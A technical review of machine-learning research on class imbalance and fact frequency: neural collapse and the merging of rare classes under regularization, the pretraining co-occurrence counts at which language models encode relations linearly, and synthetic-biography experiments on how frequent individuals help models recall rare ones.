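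Real networks approach this pattern to varying degrees. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that features shrank to their class means on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but did not shrink fully on datasets such as ImageNet, where the angles were also unequal. The pattern describes training examples, and *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) cites earlier work that found no such collapse on the test images of three standard datasets.

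### The free-feature model

A full proof for a deep network is difficult because the layers interact. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, simplified the problem by keeping only the last layer. Their model treats each training example's features as free variables, as if training could set them directly. In Hong and Ling's version, training minimizes

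average cross-entropy loss + (λ_W/2) × (sum of squared classifier weights) + (λ_H/2) × (sum of squared features).

The last two terms are regularization, which penalizes large weights and features. Without it, the network could keep lowering the loss forever by making them larger. Fang and colleagues instead cap their average squared lengths, which has a similar effect. Ordinary networks use weight decay, which penalizes the weights in every layer. Fang and colleagues proved that when all classes have the same number of examples, every optimum of their model is a simplex.

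Treating features as free is justified because a large enough network can produce almost any features for its training set. But the model leaves out the inputs, so two similar cups start no closer together than a cup and a tractor, and the model makes no prediction about a new photograph. It also describes only the optimum, which a real network may not reach. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the optimality result to two families of deep network. Regularization that is too strong can also prevent collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small network trained on MNIST never met the criterion for within-class collapse at a weight decay of 0.0005 or more.

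### Rare classes move together

Fang and colleagues then divided the classes into two groups, common classes with n_A examples each and rare classes with n_B. The imbalance ratio is R = n_A/n_B. As they increased R in numerical solutions of the model, the angles between the rare classes' classifier vectors shrank. At a finite value of R, these vectors became identical, which they called minority collapse. They proved this only in the limit as R goes to infinity, so the finite threshold was at first a numerical finding.

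Once the vectors merge, the network gives all the rare classes equal probabilities on any given input, so it can't reliably label even the rare examples it was trained on. This hardly raises the average loss, because those examples are such a small share of the training set.

The researchers tested the prediction on CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST, two sets of small images with ten classes each. They kept all the training images of each common class (5,000 in CIFAR10 and 6,000 in FashionMNIST) and reduced the rare classes. With seven common and three rare classes, the rare vectors of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, fully merged at R = 5,000 on CIFAR10, which leaves one image per rare class, and at R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves two. Complete merging was therefore an extreme case for this network, although the angles narrowed at much lower ratios.

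Another test compared R = 1 with R = 1,000 while keeping five or six images per rare class. Accuracy on new images of the rare classes was lower at R = 1,000, so the additional images of common classes had made the rare ones harder to recognize. In some runs, accuracy on the rare classes fell below 10%, because the network assigned many of their images to common classes.

### Without regularization, the angle narrows gradually

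*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same model as the penalty shrinks to zero. In that limit, the scores (the inputs to the output units) are symmetrical at any R. Up to a common scale, every training example gives its own class a score of 1 − 1/K and every other class −1/K. The correct class therefore outscores the others by the same margin for examples from rare and common classes.

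The vectors behind those scores differ in length between common and rare classes. A score is the product of a classifier vector, which all of a class's examples share, and a feature vector, which belongs to one example. For a common class, lengthening the single classifier vector adds less total length than lengthening thousands of feature vectors, and for a rare class this advantage is smaller. With ten classes, half of them rare, and R = 100, a common class's classifier vector is 2.4 times as long as a rare class's, and a rare example's feature vector is 2.9 times as long as a common example's.

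The directions change too. Part of each rare classifier vector separates the rare classes from the common ones, and part separates that class from the other rare classes. The first part helps to classify the many common examples as well, so it grows with R relative to the second. If half the classes are rare and s = √((R + 1)/2), Thrampoulidis and colleagues' formula for the cosine between two rare classifier vectors simplifies to

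(s − 2) / (s − 2 + K).

At R = 1 this cosine is −1/(K − 1), the simplex value. At R = 7 it is zero for any number of classes, so the vectors are at right angles. It approaches 1 only as R goes to infinity. The table gives the angles in degrees for ten classes. The feature angles in the last column follow from the same theorem.

| R | Common classifier vectors | Rare classifier vectors | Features of rare classes |
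|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| 10 | 98.3 | 88.1 | 100.8 |
| 100 | 98.5 | 70.2 | 103.2 |
| 1,000 | 98.5 | 47.9 | 104.1 |
| 10,000 | 98.5 | 29.2 | 104.3 |

In this limit, the output weights of rare classes move closer together, while their features move slightly farther apart. A network that confuses rare classes on new images may still have quite distinct representations of the rare examples it was trained on.

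Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained the image networks ResNet18 and VGG-13 on three datasets with imbalance ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 100. Under imbalance, both networks came closer to the predicted geometry than to a simplex. The match was worse at R = 100 than at lower ratios, and worse for features than for classifier vectors, so the last column of the table is the least certain. Rare classes also take longer to learn, so training may end well before the network reaches its final geometry.

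### Why regularization creates a threshold

The threshold is easiest to see with squared error, which Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed for any set of class sizes. In a network without bias terms (constants added to the scores), the optimal classifier vectors are at right angles and their lengths depend on class size. Let N be the total number of examples, n the size of a class, and λ = √(λ_W λ_H) the combined strength of the two penalties. The target score for the correct class is 1, but the theorem implies that the network outputs only

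1 − Nλ/√n.

If this expression is zero or negative, the class's classifier vector and features are all zero. With five classes of 500 images and five of 100, N is 3,000. At λ = 0.002, the common classes score 0.73 and the rare ones 0.40, and the common classifier vectors are about twice as long. At λ = 0.0034, the common classes score 0.54 but the rare ones score zero, because the penalty on nonzero vectors for the rare classes outweighs the reduction in loss they would bring.

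Dang and colleagues tested a six-layer network on CIFAR10 classes of 100 to 500 images, and their measures of deviation from the predicted geometry fell to 0.05 or less. Liu (2024), in *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under Imbalanced Data*, added bias terms, each of which equals its class's share of the training set at the optimum. With these biases, the classes are no longer at right angles, but the same threshold applies to the differences between rare classes of equal size. Above it, those classes merge.

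Hong and Ling found that cross-entropy has the same threshold. Rare classes merge when Nλ exceeds √n_B. With k_A common and k_B rare classes, N is n_B(k_A R + k_B), so the critical ratio is

R = (1/k_A) × [1/(λ√n_B) − k_B].

With five frequent classes, five rare classes, 100 images per rare class and λ = 0.005, the rare classes merge at R = 3. They merge at R = 39 if λ is ten times smaller, and at R = 399 if it is a hundred times smaller. The imbalance ratio alone therefore does not determine whether rare classes merge.

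This explains why Fang and colleagues found a finite threshold and Thrampoulidis and colleagues did not. When training averages the loss over all examples and the penalty stays fixed, adding common examples reduces the weight of the rare ones and raises Nλ until it crosses √n_B, even if the number of rare examples never changes. Thrampoulidis and colleagues sum the losses instead, so their penalty corresponds to Nλ. They show that no merging occurs at any finite R if this penalty is below one half. That agrees with Hong and Ling's threshold, which is at least 1 because every class has at least one example. Merging also came earlier with stronger weight decay in Fang and colleagues' networks.

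Hong and Ling tested the threshold by training ResNet18 on CIFAR10. They penalized the last-layer features directly and turned off ordinary weight decay, which made the network resemble the free-feature model. With classes of 500 and 100 images, the rare classes merged at the predicted λ of 0.0033. With λ fixed at 0.005, they merged when the common classes had about 300 images, also as predicted. The theory was less accurate about when all ten classes would merge: the predicted λ was 0.0075, but they had already merged by 0.0069. These are good tests of the mathematics, but the thresholds don't carry over directly to networks with ordinary weight decay, where Fang and colleagues needed ratios in the thousands.

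More data can help even if the ratio R stays the same. Hong and Ling proved that if every class grows while R and Nλ stay constant, the scores approach the symmetrical pattern of equal classes, although the error shrinks only as 1/log N. They state that the classifier vectors also become symmetrical. That claim is hard to reconcile with Thrampoulidis and colleagues' solution, in which the scores are symmetrical at every R but the classifier vectors are not.

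### When the theory applies to single exemplars

These results concern whole classes, but they also apply to single exemplars when each has its own label. In face recognition, for example, two people with few photographs are rare classes, so their classifier vectors may move closer together.

When exemplars share a label, however, the theory predicts that each one's share of the label's images has no lasting effect. If one of six cups supplies 35% of the "cup" images, the free-feature optimum still places the features of all the cup images at the same point, and only the total number of cup images affects where that point lies. Because the theory leaves out the inputs, it cannot predict whether the network will recognize a seventh cup.

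Fang and colleagues proved that, in their model, showing every rare example w times has the same effect as making the rare classes w times larger. If w equals R, all the angles become equal again. But in Thrampoulidis and colleagues' limit, exact repeats should have no effect, because the optimum only has to classify each distinct example by the required margin, and a second copy adds no new requirement.

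Fang and colleagues also tested repetition on FashionMNIST at R = 1,000. They compared four repetition rates (1, 10, 100 and 1,000) and reported the best accuracy on new images of the rare classes.

| Network | Common classes | No repetition | Best repetition rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 30.7% | 37.9% |
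| ResNet18 | 5 | 34.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best rate using test accuracy. Still, the best rate was never 1,000, which restores equal angles in the model. Repeating six images a thousand times can separate the classifier vectors, but it gives the network no new examples of the class.

### Keeping rare classes apart

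Changing the loss has a similar effect to repetition. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) averaged the loss within each class and then across classes, so that every class counted equally. They proved that if all features and classifier vectors have length 1, the optimum is then a simplex at any imbalance. They tested this averaging with cross-entropy in ResNet18, using CIFAR10 classes whose sizes differed by up to a factor of 100. The average cosine between a class mean and another class's classifier vector was −0.109, close to the ideal −0.111. Results were similar for a small vision transformer. With ordinary averaging and a related loss, the cosines between classes ranged from about −0.3 for the largest classes to 0.1 for the smallest.

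Equal angles may still be the wrong goal. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) argues that rare classes do better when training relaxes the simplex target than when it forces their features to collapse completely. This fits the repetition results. A few images give a poor estimate of where the rest of a class will lie, so a model can arrange its training examples perfectly and still recognize new ones poorly. Poor invariance on rare classes can make this worse.

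If only the classifier vectors of the rare classes have merged, as in the limit without regularization, a new linear readout trained on balanced data could still separate the classes. Above Hong and Ling's threshold, the features merge too, and no readout from that layer can tell the training examples of different rare classes apart. Features can also merge in contrastive learning, which uses no classifier vectors and trains features directly by pulling related examples together and pushing others apart. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that, in this setting, the features of several rare classes merge into a single vector if one class is common enough.

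A category with no training examples is the extreme case. When Li, Xiao and colleagues gave such categories classifier vectors, these vectors were all identical at the optimum and at right angles to those of the trained classes. The output layer therefore cannot distinguish two new categories, and any transfer to them has to come from the features. Evidence is mixed on whether collapse helps or harms those features. Hong and Ling cite studies in which collapsed networks learned new categories well from a few examples, and another that found collapse undesirable in some transfer tasks.

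## How often a fact must be seen before a language model encodes it linearly

A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" links a subject (France) to an object (Paris) through a relation (capital of). For some relations, one simple formula converts a language model's internal state for any subject into its state for the matching object. Such formulas are more common for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training text.

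### One map for a whole relation

Suppose a transformer reads "The capital of France is". Let s be the activity at the last token of "France" in a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer activity from which the model predicts "Paris". The computation from s to o, written F(s), passes through many nonlinear layers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested how well an affine map could replace it:

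o ≈ Ws + b.

The matrix W transforms the subject's state, and b is a constant shift. The same W and b have to work for France, Japan and every other country. Researchers call such a map a linear relational embedding.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated the map from the model's own behaviour instead of training it. Close to the state s_i of an example subject, a first-order approximation gives

F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i(s − s_i),

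where J_i, the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each entry of the output changes with each entry of s. Averaging over eight example subjects gives

W = mean of J_i, and b = mean of [F(s_i) − J_i s_i].

Each example's prompt also includes the other seven facts, so the model is likely to give the right kind of answer. The resulting slope is too shallow, so the researchers multiply W by a constant β greater than 1. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters by writing the map as the mean of F(s_i) + βJ_i(s − s_i). The first term is the same for every subject, so if it dominates, the map gives nearly the same answer for every country.

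Two tests measure the quality of a map. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. It measures agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right. Causality tests whether the map can be used to change the model's answer. To turn "Paris" into "Rome", the researchers run the map backwards to find the necessary change in the subject's state:

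Δs = W⁻¹(o_Rome − o_Paris).

They add this change to the state for "France" and let the model finish its computation. The edit succeeds if the model predicts "Rome". They compute the change with an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions, because a full inverse would amplify the weak ones until they dominated the edit.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. A model can therefore recall facts without encoding them linearly.

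### The counts at which good maps appear

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of these maps with the training data. They used 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with more than 10,000 distinct subjects and objects. They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

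Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-J and two versions of OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The OLMo developers published the order of the training data, so the researchers could reconstruct the batches and count how often a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. They did this for eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J they had only document counts for the whole dataset. They relied mainly on causality scores because faithfulness scores can be misleadingly high when an early checkpoint predicts the same token for almost every input.

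Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

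These thresholds held throughout training. Relations with enough co-occurrences already had good maps at the first OLMo checkpoint, when other relations did not, so time spent in training cannot explain the difference. If mentions occur evenly, a relation with a final average of 50,000 co-occurrences passes 1,000 by that checkpoint, while one with a final average of 1,000 reaches 1,000 only at the end. Similarly, in the two-layer equation discussed earlier, an item's progress depends on its frequency multiplied by training time.

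Good maps and good recall usually develop together. In the final OLMo-7B model, causality and accuracy with five example facts in the prompt differed by 11 percentage points on average. The relation between stars and constellations was an exception, with 84% accuracy but only 44% causality. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average. For the relation between foods and their countries, a good map developed before good recall. At one stage, causality was 65% and accuracy was 42%.

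The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't mean that a model must see each fact 1,000 times. A relation with 100 pairs would have an average of 1,000 if one pair appeared 100,000 times and the others never did. The thresholds also aren't strict minimums, because some relations below them had good maps.

### Inferring training frequency from the maps

Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the maps to estimate how often a name appeared in training. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on facts from some relations and tested it on facts from others. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the right answer, while the other also used faithfulness and causality. A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

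The version with the map measures estimated object frequencies for OLMo-7B correctly about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more often than the version without them. Its average error was a factor of about 8 (2.1 on a natural-log scale), compared with about 67 for the other version.

The researchers then fitted the random forest on one model and applied it to another with different training data, adjusting only for the total number of training tokens. The table shows the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true value.

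| Fitted on | Tested on | Predicted count | With map measures | Without map measures | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-7B | GPT-J | Object | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| OLMo-7B | GPT-J | Subject-object pair | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| GPT-J | OLMo-7B | Object | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-J | OLMo-7B | Subject-object pair | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method transferred fairly well from OLMo-7B to GPT-J for object counts. In the other direction it was only slightly better than guessing the average, and for pairs the difference was negligible. Individual errors could be very large. Given the star Arcturus, the method predicted 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes, which actually appeared 2,817 times. For "Princess Diana", which appeared 27,094 times, it predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The maps therefore carry some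 information about training frequency, but an estimate from a single fact is unreliable.

### Whether frequency is the cause

Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes good maps to form. Showing this would have required retraining models with altered frequencies, which was too expensive. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* altered frequencies when training language models with 163 million weights to compare countries. Equal frequencies led these models to learn the correct comparison sooner. This is causal evidence about the models' answers, but it does not establish that their internal maps became more linear.

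The correlation with co-occurrence was also weaker in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness for 28 relations and found rank correlations of 0.57 with object frequency, 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.14 with subject frequency. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Merullo and colleagues, because the two groups used different relations, quality measures and counting methods. Still, the higher correlation with object frequency gives reason to doubt that co-occurrence is always the best predictor.

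A measure that ignores the relation correlated better with faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues used the neutral prompt "France is known for" to measure how strongly the state for "France" favoured the answer the model would later give to a question such as what its capital is. Across the 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The researchers conclude that the quality of the map depends largely on how readily the subject evokes the answer. Frequent co-occurrence could make the subject evoke the answer more readily, so this finding does not rule out an effect of frequency.

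People are rarely mentioned with their parents, or companies with their chief executives, but these relations also have almost as many possible answers as subjects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a very large set of answers may itself prevent a linear encoding at a single layer. Scoring only the first token is also a problem, because a map can reproduce that token without identifying the right answer. In the relation between people and their universities, the model's predicted token was just "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

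Frequent and rare facts may also differ in wording. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) trained language models on Wikipedia and identified mentions of each entity, including pronouns and descriptions such as "the team". Of the measures compared, how often a fact's subject and object appeared together best predicted whether a model recalled the fact. But the largest model learned about 8% of the facts in the rarest group, with one to ten co-occurrences, and forgot about 5% of those with more than 1,000. Among frequent facts, those it answered correctly were more likely to have appeared with both entities named explicitly. If explicit naming helps a model learn, a raw count doesn't separate the number of mentions from their quality.

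### Whether a rare pair can use the common map

If a model has learned a map from countries to capitals from frequent examples such as France, Japan and Brazil, it might be able to apply that map to a country it has rarely seen. It would still have to learn which capital belongs to that country, but not a new way to retrieve it. An average score across all country-capital pairs cannot test this, since a high average may come mostly from the frequent pairs.

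There is evidence that linear structure helps a model extend new knowledge to other subjects. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) first measured how accurately a linear readout recovered the answers in a known relation from the subjects' states. They then replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Paris, for example, might be paired with "crab" instead of "Europe". They trained the model on the new pairs for some places and tested whether it also paired others in Europe, such as Munich, with "crab".

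Across 70 relations in each of 11 models, readout accuracy correlated with success on new subjects at r = 0.87 to 0.92. Adjusting for how often the subjects appeared in a large training corpus left the correlation at 0.85 to 0.91, so subject frequency does not explain the link between linearity and transfer. However, the adjustment did not include how often subjects and objects appeared together, and the experiment did not test whether training on frequent subjects helps rare ones specifically.

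Rohweder and colleagues compared 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B correctly identified both cities. The map for capitals gave the right answer for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 added countries, which are rarer in text. For Kazakhstan it returned the country's own name, and for Ivory Coast and Morocco it returned Paris. If the two groups were equally easy, a gap at least this large in favour of the original countries would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the map works less well for rarer countries. The results do show that the model can answer correctly about a capital that the map gets wrong.

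Some apparent failures for rare subjects occur because the model confuses one subject with another. When Rohweder and colleagues examined the model's state for the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better. In such cases, even a perfectly linear map would give the wrong answer. Testing directly whether rare pairs benefit from frequent ones requires changing the frequent pairs while keeping the rare ones fixed, as experiments with synthetic biographies do.

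### Whether common and rare tokens use different circuits

A model might also process frequent and rare inputs with different internal machinery. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractor words and the same five words again, then has to predict the target. Each sequence draws all its words from one of four frequency bands, each covering a 3.5-fold range. The task is the same in every band and requires no stored facts.

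A circuit here is a small set of connections between a model's components that can perform the task almost as well as the full model. To find one, the researchers removed connections if replacing their activity with activity from a scrambled sequence hardly changed the output. They ran this search three times for each band and three times for a mixture of all four, in each of five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which produced 75 circuits.

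At first, the models seemed to have specialized circuits. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words kept 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger.

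Further tests suggested that the bands share a common computation. Adding the connections found in only one band to the core present in all bands helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped the original band. A larger core, made up of connections found in most bands, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model with more than 70 million weights. The researchers also swapped internal activity between bands and found it interchangeable. To check that their methods could detect specialization, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the methods distinguished the two rules.

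Different searches can therefore find different connections that perform the same function. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same result, except that circuits found with rarer words no longer transferred better in most models. The main test could have missed differences of up to one to three percentage points and did not cover specialization within components. Copying requires no stored facts, so the result also does not show that rare and common facts use the same map.

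Frequency may affect how quickly a language model develops a shared mechanism for different constructions. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compared embedded questions, such as "I know what she bought", with pseudo-clefts, such as "What she bought was a car", which are about 15 times rarer. Models eventually used a shared mechanism for both, but it developed more gradually for pseudo-clefts.

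### Frequency effects in word embeddings

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Older methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed embedding, based on the words that appear near it. Some relations can then be represented by adding a constant shift, without the matrix W. For example, the embedding of "king", minus that of "man", plus that of "woman", is close to that of "queen". In transformer experiments, Hernandez and colleagues found that a shift alone was much less faithful than the full affine map.

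Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), cited by Merullo and colleagues, found that such analogies form in these embeddings only when the frequencies of the words involved meet certain conditions. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a transformer whose representation of a word depends on its context, and found that rare words occupied less varied regions of the space, which distorted measures of similarity. A difference in cosine similarity between common and rare words may therefore partly reflect frequency instead of meaning.

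In word embeddings, a relation can hold for pairs of words the model has never seen together. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that an analogy can persist even after all the word pairs that express it, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", are removed from the corpus. The remaining text still shows which other words each one appears with, and that is enough to place "queen" correctly. Many facts can't be inferred this way. If a corpus never mentions a person together with their mother, the surrounding text may give no clue to her name, however well the map from person to mother works for other people.

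## How frequent individuals help a language model recall rare ones

Web text is poor for testing whether common facts help a model recall rare ones, because researchers don't control how often it mentions each person or in what words. A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have seen that exact question in training. Researchers therefore train small language models on biographies of invented people.

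### Invented people with six attributes

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people with unique names. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They drew the first five attributes independently at random, so a model could not infer someone's university from their birth city. The employer determined the city of work.

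In one dataset, each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute. The researchers made each sentence from one of about 50 templates, which are sentence patterns with blanks for the name and the attribute. In a second dataset, the language model Llama wrote the biographies in a more natural style.

They trained a language model on everyone's biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?". They then asked it about the other half and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about these people, so the model had to use what it had stored from their biographies.

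With a single biography per person, this mostly failed. The model saw each biography about 540 times and could predict the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy when it read the biography again. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model with 682 million weights that saw each biography 1,350 times did no better.

Varying the text helped far more than repeating it. Every row of this table used the same number of training steps, so giving a person five texts did not increase that person's total presentations.

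| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---:|
| One text, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One text, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To help explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear readout to predict each attribute from the model's activity at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one text per person in the standard order, the readout identified a person's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text instead of to the name. When it had trained on five reworded and reordered texts per person, the readout identified all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared. The model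 had linked the facts to the name, which is the only part of a biography that a question repeats.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found a similar result in two newer models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. When prompts were worded in new ways, both models exactly reproduced about 3% of attributes if each person had one biography and 81% to 83% if each had five. When the number of biographies varied randomly around an average of five, the figures were 78% and 83%. But only about 3% of people would have had exactly one biography in that condition, so these averages are weak evidence of how well the models recalled those people's attributes.

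### The celebrity effect

Allen-Zhu and Li then added a second group of 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities. Each celebrity had five biographies in different wordings, while each person in the original group still had one. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on the original group.

| Dataset | Accuracy on rare people without celebrities | With celebrities |
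|---|---:|---:|
| Templates, random sentence order | 4.4% | 86.8% |
| Written by Llama | 10.0% | 76.3% |

The text about the rare people was the same in both conditions. Fine-tuning instead on questions about half of the rare people made little difference, so the benefit came from the celebrities' biographies. The linear readouts also showed that the model now tied rare people's attributes more directly to their names.

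Each rare person probably also appeared fewer times in training. Celebrities supplied five of every six biographies (the paper gives their share as one sixth, which appears to be a mistake), so at the usual number of training steps, each rare person would have appeared about 90 times instead of 540.

The benefit depended on how similar the two groups' biographies were. It was smaller, but still present, when the rare people's sentences were always in the standard order while the celebrities' were shuffled, and when the rare people's biographies used the full name in every sentence while the celebrities' used it only once. When both groups had Llama-written biographies that repeated the full name, accuracy on the rare people was 82.2%.

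When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the text about celebrities with a mixture of Wikipedia and books, which made up half of the training text, the model became better at English but still struggled with questions about the rare people. The celebrity text therefore helped by showing the model similar facts about other people in varied forms.

In a related experiment, they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. It first learned facts about the first half from the questions, then connected those facts with the same people's biographies. It was only later able to answer questions about people who appeared solely in biographies.

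Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention. In their simplified one-layer model, a token receives less attention if it occurs with many different answers. A phrase such as "earned a degree in" can precede any field of study, so it barely helps predict the correct one. More varied biographies combine each phrase with more answers, which shifts attention toward the name. In trained one-layer models, the correlation between attention and their measure of answer diversity was below −0.8. Celebrity biographies that share sentence patterns with those of rare people could shift attention in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

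In the celebrity experiment, celebrities appeared more often than rare people and in more wordings, so this experiment alone can't separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of frequency, every biography needs new wording, no matter how often its subject appears.

### A plateau before the first facts

For *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 templates for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 of these in training and kept the other five for testing. Each time a person appeared, they generated a new biography with randomly chosen templates in a random order. Their usual setup had 64,000 people, a transformer with 44 million weights and 16,000 training steps of 128 biographies each. Under even sampling, that is 32 biographies per person.

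They measured the model's loss on the attributes alone. A model that has learned which attributes are possible, but nothing about individuals, can do no better than assign equal probability to every option. With 100 fields of study, its loss on that attribute is ln(100), or about 4.6. A lower average loss shows that the model has learned something about particular people.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned the range of possible answers, such as which cities and companies exist. The loss then plateaued at the level expected of a model with no knowledge of individuals. Finally, the model began to learn who had which attributes. The same phases appeared with different learning rates and model sizes, and even in a recurrent network, which processes text in order without attention.

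The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the plateau ends after roughly the same number of presentations per person. One statistical explanation is that the model can learn that attributes belong to individuals only after several presentations of the same person.

Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model also has to develop a circuit for recall. Earlier studies of language models describe the process roughly as follows:

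1. An early attention layer combines the parts of a name at its last token.
2. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, use the combined name to look up stored facts about the person.
3. A later attention layer selects the requested fact and brings it to the position where the model has to predict it.

If attention does not select the person's name, an error in predicting their university sends much of its gradient to irrelevant words, so the feed-forward layers receive only a weak signal about which name to associate with that university. Once attention selects the name, each error changes the right association, and learning speeds up.

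To test this, the researchers trained a reference model and saved it at several stages. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those a saved model produced on the same text. The new model still had to learn all the facts itself.

Attention patterns from later in the plateau made it learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau. Patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to words that indicated the kind of attribute, which helped it guess a plausible city but not the right one.

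This experiment is good evidence that learning useful attention patterns causes much of the delay. It does not identify which attention heads perform each step. For that, the researchers relied on a correlation: as the plateau went on, the model attended more to the name when it was about to predict an attribute.

### Uneven frequencies shorten the plateau

If the recall circuit works for everyone, the model can develop it on a small group of frequent people and then use it for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making each person's frequency proportional to rank^(−α). Raising α shortened the plateau at first. With 16,000 training steps, the plateau was shortest at α between 0.6 and 0.8 for every population size. Above that range it lengthened again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

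The cost is fewer presentations of everyone else. With 64,000 people and the usual 2,048,000 biographies, the formula gives these approximate counts:

| Exponent α | Most common person | Person at rank 32,000 | Rarest person |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 22,900 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 175,900 | 5 | 3 |

After the plateau, the people who appear least often limit learning about the whole population, so uniform frequencies work best. The best α for the final loss therefore depends on how much of training the plateau occupies. The best α rose when there were more people or fewer training steps. Skewed frequencies helped less when training was long enough for the plateau to be a small part of it.

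The researchers also tried a simpler distribution, in which one group of celebrities appeared more often and everyone else appeared equally often, and found benefits similar to those of the power law. Since every biography was new, frequency alone can produce some of the celebrity effect. The gains were much larger in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, possibly because it used a single unchanging text for each rare person, which left far more room for improvement.

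Changing the frequencies during training worked better than any fixed distribution. The model first trained on a subset of people, which shortened the plateau, and then on everyone equally. A model's final weights retain little from the examples presented before the end of the plateau, so concentrating those examples on a few people does little harm.

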